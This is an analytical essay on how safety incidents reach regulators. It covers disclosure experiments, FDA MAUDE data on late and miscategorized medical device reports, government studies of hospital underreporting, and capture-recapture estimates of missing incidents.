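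Private complaints cut the rate of daily violations by about 24% relative to the control group, and public ones cut it by about 62%. Among the private complaints, Buntaine and colleagues found no reliable difference between telling the regulator and telling the company, and little extra benefit from telling both. When the researchers paid for about ten extra likes and shares on a public complaint, the chance that regulators would investigate on site rose by nearly 65%.

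The choice between complaining to the company and complaining to the regulator can still matter when the regulator doesn't already know about the problem. In this trial, regulators already had the emissions data, so all they learned from a complaint was that a member of the public was unhappy about a violation. But if a nurse phones a pump maker about an injury the regulator has never heard of, the regulator still doesn't know about it. The trial is better evidence on what happens after a regulator learns of a problem. More than a third of the monitored plants broke a limit in 2019, when regulators could see the figures in real time, and enforcement improved when other people could see the complaint too.

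Computer security researchers have run similar trials with warnings about weaknesses in real networks. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified thousands of organisations, either directly or through a computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates the handling of security problems. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's registered contact worked best, which is consistent with the case for telling whoever can fix the fault, but most contacts did nothing.

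Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, identified 2,320 operators whose networks let out traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers often use to flood websites with data. The researchers warned some operators privately, some through a national CERT and some on a mailing list that other operators read. None of these groups fixed the problem significantly more often than operators who received no warning.

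An earlier study without a control group credited warnings about the same flaw with raising the repair rate by about 50%. Lone and colleagues saw operators fixing their networks without any warning, so the earlier study may have counted repairs that would have happened anyway. The same error is easy to make when a country changes its incident reporting rules and the number of reports goes up.

Evidence on who should send such warnings is also mixed. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* describes a trial with three senders and 581 compromised German websites, and calls earlier findings on senders and framing "often inconsistent". All of these security trials measured repairs rather than what a regulator learned.

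### When the company breaks the bad news itself

On the company-first route, the regulator usually hears the company's version before any other. Psychologists have studied a related tactic called stealing thunder, in which someone reveals damaging information about themselves before anyone else can.

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested whether it matters to mock jurors who first discloses damaging evidence. In their first study, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it and the prosecutor then repeated it. In a second study, 148 students heard a civil negligence case in which either a key witness or the opposing lawyer brought up damaging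 evidence about the witness.

In both studies, Williams and colleagues found that damaging evidence had significantly less effect when the side it hurt raised it first, even in the assault trial, where those jurors heard it twice. The researchers' analysis suggested that the evidence had less effect because people trusted the side that had disclosed it.

Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that disclosing damaging evidence first swayed mock jurors even when the speaker did not try to make it sound unimportant. If regulators react the same way, a company would gain something from reporting first even if its report were flat and factual, and a rule requiring neutral wording would not remove the advantage.

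Results are less consistent when a company is speaking to its customers. In *Softening the blow* (2013), it made no difference whether a company with a good reputation disclosed the bad news itself, but self-disclosure helped other companies considerably. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found an advantage when a company had done something immoral but none when its product had caused harm, which is the case most like a faulty pump. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that self-disclosure may not work equally well in every culture, though six pairs are too few to isolate the cause.

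Lee's *Weathering the crisis* (2016) is the most useful of these studies for thinking about regulators. It found that going first worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them, and was less effective when they were. Regulators know that a manufacturer has an interest in how its report reads, so I expect a weaker effect on them than on students or shoppers. Lee also found that going first did not change how severe people thought the crisis was. If that holds for regulators, reporting first would not make a regulator treat an injury as minor, but it might make the regulator more willing to believe the company's explanation of the cause.

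These experiments don't establish how a professional would react. Professional reviewers of device reports deal with the same manufacturers year after year, remember which explanations turned out to be wrong, and can ask for the pump's logs. A direct test would be to give experienced reviewers the same incident file and have half of them read the manufacturer's explanation before the raw evidence and half read it after.

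Every comparison between a first and a second speaker also involved bad news that came out either way. Stealing thunder can therefore explain why a company that expects a newspaper story would call the regulator the day before, but it gives a company little reason to disclose bad news that is unlikely to get out. No one in these studies risked a lawsuit by speaking, either. *How to tell the crisis* describes a common disagreement inside companies, in which communications staff urge quick and full disclosure and the company holds back for fear of the legal consequences.

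None of these experiments sent real incident reports to a safety regulator by different routes and measured what it learned. Such a trial looks feasible for medical devices. A regulator could pick hospitals at random and have them send it a copy of every injury report that now goes only to the manufacturer. Comparing those copies with the manufacturers' own reports would show how many severe incidents the companies forward. Comparing hospitals' reports with their internal records, in both the selected group and the rest, would show whether staff say less when they know a regulator is reading.

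## What manufacturers' reports to the FDA show about delay and wording

The predictions can be tested on real reports in MAUDE, the FDA's medical device database. It contains hospital reports since 1991, voluntary reports since 1993 and manufacturers' reports since August 1996. Chen (2026), in *FDA MAUDE Trends 2020–2025*, counted 2.89 million entries for 2025, up from 1.57 million in 2020. Ten manufacturers filed 54% of the 2025 entries. The FDA moved the data into its new Adverse Event Monitoring System by the end of May 2026, but the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), notes that the duties to report stayed the same, so reports still take the same route to the FDA.

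Besides the three dates, each entry has a category, codes for what went wrong, and a written description. The manufacturer can add its own evaluation in a separate box and send follow-up reports later. The FDA's list of fields also includes the date a hospital sent its report to the manufacturer. When that date is filled in, it provides an outside check on the date the manufacturer says it learned of the event.

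### How many reports arrive late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, studied 4,432,548 initial reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and the end of 2022. For each report, they counted the days between the manufacturer learning of the event and the FDA receiving the report.

| Time from manufacturer learning to FDA receiving | Reports | Share |
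|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, began with "over 1.2 million" reports that missed the deadline. That figure is the sum of the last three rows of the table, but only 600,497 of those reports were demonstrably late. The others had no usable date, and some had dates that would mean the FDA received the report before the manufacturer knew of the event. In the paper's more careful wording, which Healthcare Purchasing News quoted in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline* (2025), these reports were "not demonstrably submitted" in time.

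Among the reports with usable dates, 16% were late. The share among all reports could be anywhere from 13.5%, if every undated report was on time, to 29%, if every one was late.

If a manufacturer leaves out the date on which it learned of an event, nobody can tell from the database whether it met the deadline. Everhart and colleagues recommended that the FDA make the date compulsory on its electronic form. They also warned that some of the dates manufacturers did supply may be wrong. Some of the 71% may have been late as well, because urgent reports are due within five working days and, according to MedTech Dive, the database did not show which reports those were. (The FDA's current list of fields does include the time limit that applied.)

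### Three companies and their backlogs

Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports, with Becton Dickinson filing 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Most manufacturers therefore filed few late reports, and an industry-wide average represents few companies.

Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer had been reporting steadily and on time, then sent all the late reports in the month it recalled the device. This fits the prediction that late reports cluster around outside events, although here the event was the company's own recall. Everhart told AHCJ that the bunching suggests manufacturers may be holding on to information, "maybe not in a nefarious way".

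A Becton Dickinson spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company's share of the reports followed from observations at an inspection in March 2020, and that the company had gone back through 2 million service records dating to 2018. The spokesperson said the reports came from records found in that review, not from customer complaints the company had held back.

This is plausible, and it would explain why so many reports arrived together. It also means that signs of reportable faults had been in the company's files, in some cases for a year or more, without anyone treating them as incidents. The regulator learns of a fault just as late whether the company hides a record or fails to read it, but the remedies differ. Inspections might do a great deal to get neglected service records checked, while heavier fines for concealment would do little.

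A backlog can also distort the figures for a whole year. Chen found that CareFusion, a Becton Dickinson subsidiary, filed 871,329 entries in 2022 (29.5% of that year's total) and only 154,744 in 2023. Everhart and colleagues' figures imply only about 151,000 late reports from Becton Dickinson over their entire study period. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Chen included follow-ups and counted each device separately. Even so, most of CareFusion's 2022 entries must have had no usable date or counted as on time. If some of them came from old service records, whether they counted as on time would depend on when the company said it became aware of the fault. A report of a fault recorded in 2018 looks prompt if the company gives that date as 2022, when a reviewer opened the file.

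### Whether companies report deaths more slowly

In Everhart and colleagues' totals for devices, reports of deaths were late less often than reports of malfunctions. We would expect the opposite if companies delayed the most damaging news.

| Category | Reports | Demonstrably late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Serious injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

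The theory predicted this for American devices, since the FDA should hear of deaths from hospitals anyway. But companies may simply deal with deaths first, or expect the FDA to read those reports more closely. The shares would also change if undated reports were more common in one category than another.

Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Selective reporting could explain this gap, but so many of the late reports came from 13 devices that a few backlogs could also produce it.

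*Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (Mishali, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared reporting delays by type of reporter for 1991 to 2022. Manufacturers took an average of 80 days to report a death after learning of it, compared with 46 days for hospitals and other facilities and 40 days for distributors. For malfunctions, manufacturers averaged 89 days and distributors 44.

Hospitals' average is shorter than manufacturers', but it exceeds their limit by a larger multiple. Their limit for deaths is ten working days, or about two weeks, so an average of 46 days is more than three times as long. The manufacturers' average of 80 days is less than three times their limit of 30. Averages are also sensitive to a few extreme delays. If 90% of reports took 20 days and the rest took 620, the average would be 80 days even though most reports met the deadline. Something like this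 is probably happening in Everhart and colleagues' data, where the late reports are very late.

For drugs, the pattern by severity is reversed. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that companies were more likely to delay reports of deaths than of other outcomes. About 85% of American reports of bad reactions to drugs go to the manufacturer, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. If a reaction is both serious and missing from the drug's label, the company must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days of hearing of it. BioPharma Dive puts the paper's sample at 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014, of which 160,383, roughly one in ten, were late. About 40,500 of the late reports concerned deaths.

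The contrast could arise because hospitals must by law report deaths involving devices to the FDA, while doctors report drug reactions voluntarily. A drug company therefore runs less risk that the FDA will hear of a death from someone else. The contrast is consistent with companies reporting sooner when someone else may report the same death, but nobody has tested this explanation directly, and drugs and devices differ in many other ways.

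Companies can also have innocent reasons for delay. Karaca-Mandic acknowledged in the Minnesota Daily article *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events* that an investigation can take longer than 15 days, and deaths may well take the longest to investigate. A Tufts University researcher told BioPharma Dive that companies shouldn't put speed ahead of accuracy. The rules largely address these concerns by letting a company report what it knows on time and send its findings later as a follow-up.

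Karaca-Mandic also thought the results probably understated the problem. She told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA*, that a company can downgrade a serious reaction to a non-serious one, which is then left out of the data on late reports.

### Deaths in the wrong category

Researchers can look for this kind of downgrading in device reports because each entry contains both a category and a description of the event. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) searched MAUDE for reports that were not categorized as deaths but whose text suggested that the patient had died.

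Researchers first used software to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", which picked out 290,141. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths. They had filed the other 139,000 or so as injuries, malfunctions or "other", or had given no category.

Software alone could not determine which of the 139,000 reports described a death. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023), a study of a birth control implant, shows why. It found 5,558 uses of "death" and related words in 4,994 reports, but only ten of those reports involved a death. Most of the others used the word to say that no death had occurred. Lalani and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 1,000 reports from outside the death category.

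About 23% of the sampled reports described a death. Applied to all 139,000 reports that the software flagged but reporters had not filed as deaths, that rate gives roughly 31,552 deaths in other categories. Adding the 151,145 reports filed as deaths brings the total to 182,697, so 17% of all deaths were in the wrong category. ICIJ confused the two percentages in *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*, giving 23% as the share of deaths that reporters had filed under something else.

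The FDA replied that many of the disputed reports concerned high-risk devices, which doctors often use in people who are already very ill. The reporter may have had good reason to think the device played no part in the death, and a category other than death would then be correct. But Lalani and colleagues note that the FDA also wants a report filed as a death when the cause is unknown. And since manufacturers write nearly all the reports, the manufacturer usually decides whether its own device played a part.

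A report's category can also wrongly suggest that a device caused a death. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines a set of reports on devices that use artificial intelligence. Only two had the category "death", both for a blood glucose monitor, and according to the text of both reports, the death was unrelated to the device.

The category may determine how closely the FDA looks at a report. Lalani and colleagues wrote that the agency must review every report of a death but does not routinely review all reports of injuries and malfunctions. An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it reviews all reports. Both could be right if staff read the death reports one by one and only screen the rest. According to Chen's figures, the FDA received about 36 death reports a day in 2025, out of some 7,900 entries.

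If Lalani and colleagues describe the FDA's practice correctly, the agency concentrates its checks on the most serious category, which is the opposite of the best policy under Kaplow and Shavell's model.

### How hospitals and manufacturers describe failures

*Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources*, also by Mishali's team, compares what different kinds of reporters wrote in MAUDE reports from 2005 to 2022. The team checked how often each kind of reporter indicated a problem with the product and sorted the codes for what went wrong into broad groups.

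| | Manufacturers | Hospitals and other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reports indicating a product problem | 29.2% | 56.7% |
| Codes blaming the device | 36.3% | 54.3% |
| Codes giving no known cause | 32% | 11.4% |

Hospitals were thus nearly twice as likely as manufacturers to indicate a problem with the product. But 30.8% of the hospitals' codes concerned how people had used the device, and those people are usually hospital staff. At most about 12% of manufacturers' codes could have blamed use, because the rest fell into the four groups. The two sides therefore do not appear to have been blaming each other; manufacturers stood out for how often they named no cause.

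Manufacturers were almost three times as likely as hospitals to choose a code that did not explain the failure, which counts against the argument that they are best placed to explain it.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the two groups reported different incidents. Infusion pumps and dental implants were the most common devices in manufacturers' reports, while hospitals reported most often on tubing for blood vessels, electrosurgical tools and heart pumps. Hospitals may also report mainly when a device has obviously broken, whereas manufacturers have to deal with every vague complaint they receive. Distributors' reports show how much the mix of devices matters. Distributors indicated a product problem in only 2.7% of reports, but 89% of their reports were about dental implants, where the usual complaint is that the implant failed to bond with the bone.

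A fairer test would compare the hospital's and the manufacturer's reports on the same event. MAUDE has a field showing whether a hospital also reported to the FDA, so researchers could look for such pairs, at least among reports of deaths.

Vague codes remain common. openFDA, the FDA's public data service, listed 67,215 recent reports with the code "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" in data updated in September 2026. It was the fourth most common problem code, well ahead of "Break". Kenner reports that the same description appeared in 57% of the summary reports in the recent BMJ study. A manufacturer may choose this code because it looked hard and found nothing, never got the device back, or didn't look. A reader might be able to learn which reason applies only from the text of the report.

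### Which reports lead to warnings

Late or vague reports do more harm because many of the FDA's safety warnings about devices begin with reports. Noam Tau and Daniel Shepshelovich traced the origins of 93 such warnings issued between 2011 and 2019. Schneider (2020), in *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs*, reports that 44 began with reports to the FDA and 32 with the agency's own work, such as routine inspections, studies it had ordered or the discovery of unauthorised marketing. Reports also more often prompted warnings that involved a risk of death, mainly because of defibrillators and operating room equipment.

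Reports matter, but these figures can't show which route matters most. Tau and Shepshelovich class the 44 cases as direct reporting, which includes reports from manufacturers, patients and doctors. The FDA had also never authorized 38 of the 93 devices, and their makers may not have been filing reports at all. The study covers only problems that ended in a warning, so it would omit any danger the agency missed because reports were late or badly categorized.

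Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst, drew a firm conclusion about routes in a commentary on the study. She wanted the FDA to make doctors report faulty devices to it directly, with a copy going to the manufacturer at the same time, and to require the device's unique identification number on every report. This is the parallel route. Tomes argued that it would reveal problems sooner and make it more likely that all the relevant details reached the agency. She owns Device Events, a company that sells software for searching such reports, so she has a commercial interest in better ones. (She is also a co-author, as Madris Kinard, of the study of misfiled deaths.)

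The evidence on delay and wording gives her proposal some support. A direct copy would reach the FDA without waiting in a manufacturer's backlog, and hospitals name a cause more often than manufacturers do. But a duty to report may not produce many reports. Hospitals must already report deaths, yet they file very few of the reports in MAUDE, and their death reports are late on average.

### Lawyers and the Essure reports

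Reports from outside the company have their own problems. Patients may not know their device's model or when something went wrong, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt thousands of reports at once, some about events from years earlier. Essure, a coil that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent birth control, is a useful example because reports about it came from several sources.

Between 2002 and 2013, women made about 32,000 complaints to Essure's manufacturer, while the FDA received 1,023 reports, according to MedTech Dive. Bayer bought the manufacturer in 2013, and the FDA required a prominent warning on the product in 2016. Bayer stopped American sales at the end of 2018. Zou and colleagues found 4,994 reports in MAUDE from the first ten months of that year, nearly five times as many as the FDA had received from 2002 to 2013.

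These reports often contained little detail. In a random sample of 500, only 199 gave any information about when the event happened, and 187 identified no problem with the device or its use. Among all the reports that recorded the original reporter's occupation, only three listed a physician. Lawyers were the original reporters in six of the ten reports of deaths.

Bayer itself filed 90% of the reports, however, including all ten about deaths, so direct reporting isn't to blame for this. When a lawyer writes to a manufacturer about an injured client, the manufacturer may have to pass the claim on to the FDA, and it can't add details that the lawyer has left out. A wave of claims can therefore reach the regulator by the company-first route as well. A lawyer's involvement also doesn't make a claim false. The earlier gap between complaints and reports suggests that many women had been telling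 the company about their injuries for years without the FDA hearing of them, although not every complaint would have met the legal threshold for a report.

### What the counts cannot show

MAUDE does not record how many of each device are in use, so a rate of harm can't be calculated from its report counts alone. Suppose hospitals use 10,000 pumps of one model and 1,000 of another, and the FDA receives 100 reports about the common model and 50 about the rare one. The rare model has half as many reports but five times as many per pump.

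Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. Chen counted 9,347 death reports in 2020, 15,262 in 2024 and 13,243 in 2025. More people may have been using high-risk devices, devices may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become more willing to report. In openFDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, the FDA says that rising totals in general are probably due to better reporting. Manufacturers' reports grew to a peak in 2022, and Mishali and colleagues link that growth to a 2018 change in the rules on summary reports. But by Chen's count, one Becton Dickinson subsidiary filed more than a quarter of the 2022 entries.

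The studies of delay and wording also lack a count of the incidents that companies should have reported. Everhart and colleagues could measure lateness only in reports that eventually arrived, and Lalani and colleagues could find a misfiled death only if the reporter had mentioned it in the text. Neither method can identify companies that don't report. A manufacturer that files a backlog of old reports, as Becton Dickinson says it did, rises to the top of the list of late reporters, while one that never checks its old service records does not appear on the list.

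## Counting the incidents that never reach the regulator

The regulator's database doesn't show which reports are missing, so to count them researchers need another record of the same incidents, such as a patient's chart, an insurance claim or the memory of a nurse who was there. A nurse can describe only problems that somebody noticed, while a chart can also reveal harm that nobody recognised at the time. This difference matters because a new reporting route can directly recover only the reports that someone made and someone else failed to pass on.

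### Following device problems out of the hospital

In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, tried to trace reports of medical device problems from hospitals to the FDA. It surveyed staff at a representative sample of American community hospitals about significant problems in 1984 with ten kinds of device, including infusion pumps, heart valves and anaesthesia machines. It then contacted every organisation the hospitals had told, and every organisation those had told, until each report reached the FDA or went no further.

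GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 99% of medical device problems never reached the FDA. The figures for each stage of reporting come from *Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987), testimony to Congress by the head of GAO's evaluation division. They are estimates for all hospitals of the kind studied, assuming one significant problem from each.

| Stage | Problems | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
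| Hospital staff described a problem | 1,175 | 100% |
| They told anyone outside the hospital | 593 | About half |
| They told a manufacturer or distributor | About 540 | 46% |
| The manufacturer's central files had a record | At most about 140 | 12% or less |
| The FDA's files had a record | Fewer than 12 | Under 1% |

Chelimsky called the 46% in the table a share of the hospitals' outside reports, but a footnote suggests that about 92% of those reports went to manufacturers and distributors. The table treats the 46% as a share of all problems, which makes the two figures agree. The 12% may refer only to problems that hospitals had passed to manufacturers, in which case the central files would have held about 65 problems.

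In the notation of the earlier pump example, staff told the company about 46% of problems (*a*), and at most about 2% of those reached the FDA (*f*). Staff hardly ever told the FDA directly, so *b* was close to zero. These figures cover all problems, not just severe ones, but they show that staff reported far more problems to the company than to the FDA, and that almost none of the company's reports reached the FDA.

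The FDA's reporting rule took effect on 13 December 1984, so manufacturers had no legal duty to forward reports for most of that year. Disorganisation also seems to explain much of the loss. Hospitals made 83% of their outside reports orally, often to a sales representative. Of the reports in the manufacturers' channel, 54% went only to a regional office, and some of those sent to independent distributors may never have reached the manufacturer. Because manufacturers can forward only the reports they receive, GAO expected the new rule to help only slightly.

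Hospitals seem to have called manufacturers mainly to get equipment fixed. They reported problems almost twice as often when a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device, and the manufacturers' most common response was to repair or replace it. A regulator can't do either, so many of the 593 reports might never have been made if hospitals had needed to write to the FDA instead.

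Hospital staff were less likely to report serious problems to an outside organisation than harmless ones. They reported fewer than half of the problems that injured a patient, and they told nobody outside the hospital about the one death in the study. They also reported problems they blamed on the manufacturer, such as design flaws, more often than those they blamed on users. Hospitals therefore also filter reports in their own interest, and would still do so if reports went to the regulator first.

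### Harm in the chart but not in the incident log

GAO could count only problems that hospital staff knew about, whereas the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) started from medical records. Its reviewers screened the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Physicians then examined the suspicious cases and found 302 in which medical care had harmed a patient. Most of the examples involve infections, bleeding, drugs and falls, so this is evidence about hospital reporting in general rather than devices in particular.

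The HHS inspector general asked hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded events that had harmed patients. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) found that the systems had recorded only 40 of the 293 events for which hospitals gave answers, or 14%, although every hospital had such a system. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death.

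Administrators thought staff had probably not seen 62% of all the events as reportable. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect of treatment. Another 25% were of a type staff usually reported, and the administrators suspected staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. These explanations are the administrators' guesses, made two years later, about what staff had been thinking.

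A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012), checked whether hospitals had reported the same events to state agencies. The hospital is in the company's position here, since its own care did the harm and it learns of the event first. The memo found that state rules required hospitals to report 35 of the events, and they reported three. Six of the 32 unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals' internal systems contained only one of the 32.

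So the hospitals had logged four reportable events and forwarded three. If they had forwarded all four, the states would have received one more report but still none about the other 31 events.

However, an empty log doesn't prove that nobody knew. Some of these patients needed treatment to keep them alive, so staff must have noticed that something was wrong. HHS OIG concludes that staff did not think of it as an incident, but the log would also be empty if they had learned not to write such things down.

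The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. This time hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events, or 35%, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). They had missed 49%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that the inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%.

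The increase from 14% to 35% is partly a change in what was counted, because the new study included events that hospitals had found through other surveillance systems. Reviews of medical records flagged more than half of the captured events. Hospitals may have become better at searching their own records while staff reported no more than before.

Federal programmes or state law required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but hospitals reported five. The inspector general counted "don't know" answers as not reported. Two of the unreported events had contributed to deaths and two had caused permanent harm. Some hospitals had misread the rules. One, for example, wrongly believed that a patient had an infection on arrival. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that hospitals also fail to forward serious events they have recorded.

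Nursing homes are a larger example of the same problem. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of the office's studies, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. Staff would rarely miss a fall that serious, so failure to notice probably explains little of the gap.

### Why staff stay silent

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 surveys about medical device incidents, 18 from India and one from Saudi Arabia. It found that 94% of health workers agreed that reporting makes patients safer, but only 17% had ever reported an incident. Only 19% had attended any training on the national reporting programme, and 42% did not know it existed.

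The 17% includes people who never saw a device fail, so it is not a reporting rate. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* (Alsohime, Temsah and colleagues, 2019) gives a better figure, from a survey of 297 intensive care nurses at one hospital in Riyadh. In the past year, 198 of them had experienced a sudden malfunction, which the survey defined to include user error. Only 44 had ever reported one, so at least 154 of the 198 (78%) had never done so.

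Most nurses said they would respond to a malfunction by first examining the device as the manual instructs and then telling a supervisor. Most ranked calling the company fifth, after restarting the device and calling the hospital's engineers. When asked where to report a failure, about 2% chose the Saudi Food and Drug Authority, which runs the national reporting system. Of the 297 nurses, 195 did not know that such a system existed. By contrast, 80.5% named the manufacturer as a source of news about equipment problems.

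GAO found something similar in the United States three decades earlier, when more than half of the hospital staff it surveyed did not know they could report to the FDA. This is partly a routing problem, because people are more likely to know the company that services their equipment than the agency that regulates it. But an instruction to report to the regulator first won't help nurses who never hear it.

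Alsohime and colleagues also suggest that nurses fear legal consequences, especially if they may have used the device wrongly, but their survey did not test this.

### How many reports better routing could recover

An analyst can roughly separate the two kinds of loss by estimating how many reports the regulator would have received if every report made or logged had reached it.

| Source of the count | Reports the regulator received | Reports with perfect forwarding | Incidents in the count |
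|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, device problems in 1984 | Fewer than 12 | 593 | 1,175 |
| HHS OIG, reportable harm in 2008 | 3 | 4 | 35 |
| HHS OIG, reportable harm in 2018 | 5 | 15 | Unknown |

Routing seems decisive in the first row and almost irrelevant in the second, partly because GAO asked staff about problems they remembered, which left out any that nobody had noticed. The inspector general started from charts and found much harm that staff had never seen as an incident. The 2018 figures leave out reportable events that hospitals failed to capture, so they can't show the full loss.

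For devices, GAO's figures are the most relevant, though they are old and predate the duty to report. They suggest that a parallel route could have raised the share of noticed problems reaching the FDA from under 1% to about half, if hospitals had kept calling manufacturers as freely when the FDA would hear of it too. The FDA would still have missed more than half of the problems that injured patients.

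GAO suggested that a representative sample of hospitals could report systematically to the manufacturers, because it did not think the FDA needed every report. The health department replied that a similar effort in 1980 had failed because hospitals were reluctant and money was short.

### Why a multiplier is not enough

A regulator that cannot recover the missing reports might try to estimate the total number of incidents by multiplying the reports it has. For drugs, the best-known estimate of underreporting comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, who collected 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

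That range is too wide for a useful correction. Ten reports would represent about 56 reactions if 82% of reactions go unreported, and 500 if 98% do.

Borrowing a multiplier from another country is even riskier. German authorities recorded an average of 17 deaths a year connected with medical devices between 2005 and 2015. In *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, Gandjour (2026) scaled up figures from other countries and estimated a plausible range of 300 to 2,500. An Australian estimate that only 0.5% of device incidents get reported would imply more than 3,000 deaths, but Gandjour notes that people report deaths more often than lesser harm.

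### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose hospitals have recorded 40 incidents with a pump, an insurer has recorded 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The hospitals recorded 12 of the insurer's 30 incidents, or 40%. If they recorded 40% of all incidents too, their 40 records imply a total of 100. The general formula is

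total = (first list × second list) / incidents on both lists.

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. Severe incidents usually break this assumption because they attract everyone's attention. Suppose there are 50 severe incidents and 200 mild ones, and each list independently includes 60% of the severe incidents and 10% of the mild ones. Each list then has 50 incidents (30 severe and 20 mild), and 20 appear on both (18 severe and 2 mild). The formula gives a total of 125, which is half the true number. Applying it to severe and mild incidents separately gives the correct totals of 50 and 200.

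Dependence can also push the estimate upwards. A nurse who has phoned the manufacturer may feel no need to write to the regulator, so the lists overlap too little and the formula overestimates the total. Failing to match two records of the same incident has the same effect. The method can't be used if only one list exists, as when only the developer logs an AI system's internal tests.

### Amputations in Michigan

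Work injuries are a good test because employers, hospitals and insurers all record them. Michigan requires hospitals to send records of work-related amputations to Michigan State University, which collects them for the state health department. In *Work-Related Amputations in Michigan*, Hosner and Harduar Morano (2026) combined these records with workers' compensation claims and found 767 amputations in 2021 and 2022. The official estimate, based on a federal Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, was 300.

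Although the survey is a statistical sample rather than a set of incident reports to a regulator, it shows how many cases can go missing when employers are the only source. The survey also leaves out some workers, such as the self-employed, but this seems to explain little of the gap. CDC's *Work-Related Amputations* compared 616 known amputations in 2008 with an official estimate of 250. Only 56 of the 366 missing cases were self-employed people or farm workers whom the survey did not cover.

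Hosner and Harduar Morano do not estimate how many amputations both of their sources missed, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The hospital records listed 613 amputations and the compensation claims 271, with 117 appearing in both as amputations. The formula gives an estimated total of 613 × 271 / 117, or about 1,420 amputations.

However, another 124 of the hospital patients had compensation claims that described the injury as something other than an amputation. Counting those claims as amputations lengthens the second list to 395 and the overlap to 241, which lowers the estimate to about 1,005. The lower figure is probably too low, because nobody could identify the misdescribed claims of workers who were missing from the hospital records. The first estimate would be about right if misdescribed claims were as common among those workers as among the hospital patients, and if the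 lists were independent.

The two lists may well not be independent. A hospital that treats an injured worker often bills the employer's insurer, so the same person is more likely to appear on both lists, which lowers the estimate. Disagreement about what counts as an amputation raises it. The true total is uncertain by hundreds, but even the 767 known cases are more than twice the official figure.

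The independence assumption is a bigger problem when both lists come from the same kind of reporter. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) matched the employer survey with compensation claims in Michigan for 1999 to 2001, looking at injuries and illnesses that kept someone off work for more than seven days. The survey gave 30,800 cases a year and the two sources together gave 79,379. Capture-recapture gave 95,033, which would mean the survey counted about a third of cases.

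Both sources depend largely on employers, and an employer that hides an injury from one will probably hide it from the other, so the real total could be higher. Rosenman and colleagues point out that the Bureau had already solved this problem for deaths. After a 1987 review found that its estimates missed half of all sudden deaths at work, the Bureau began a census that combines many sources and doesn't rely on the employer knowing about the death or answering a survey.

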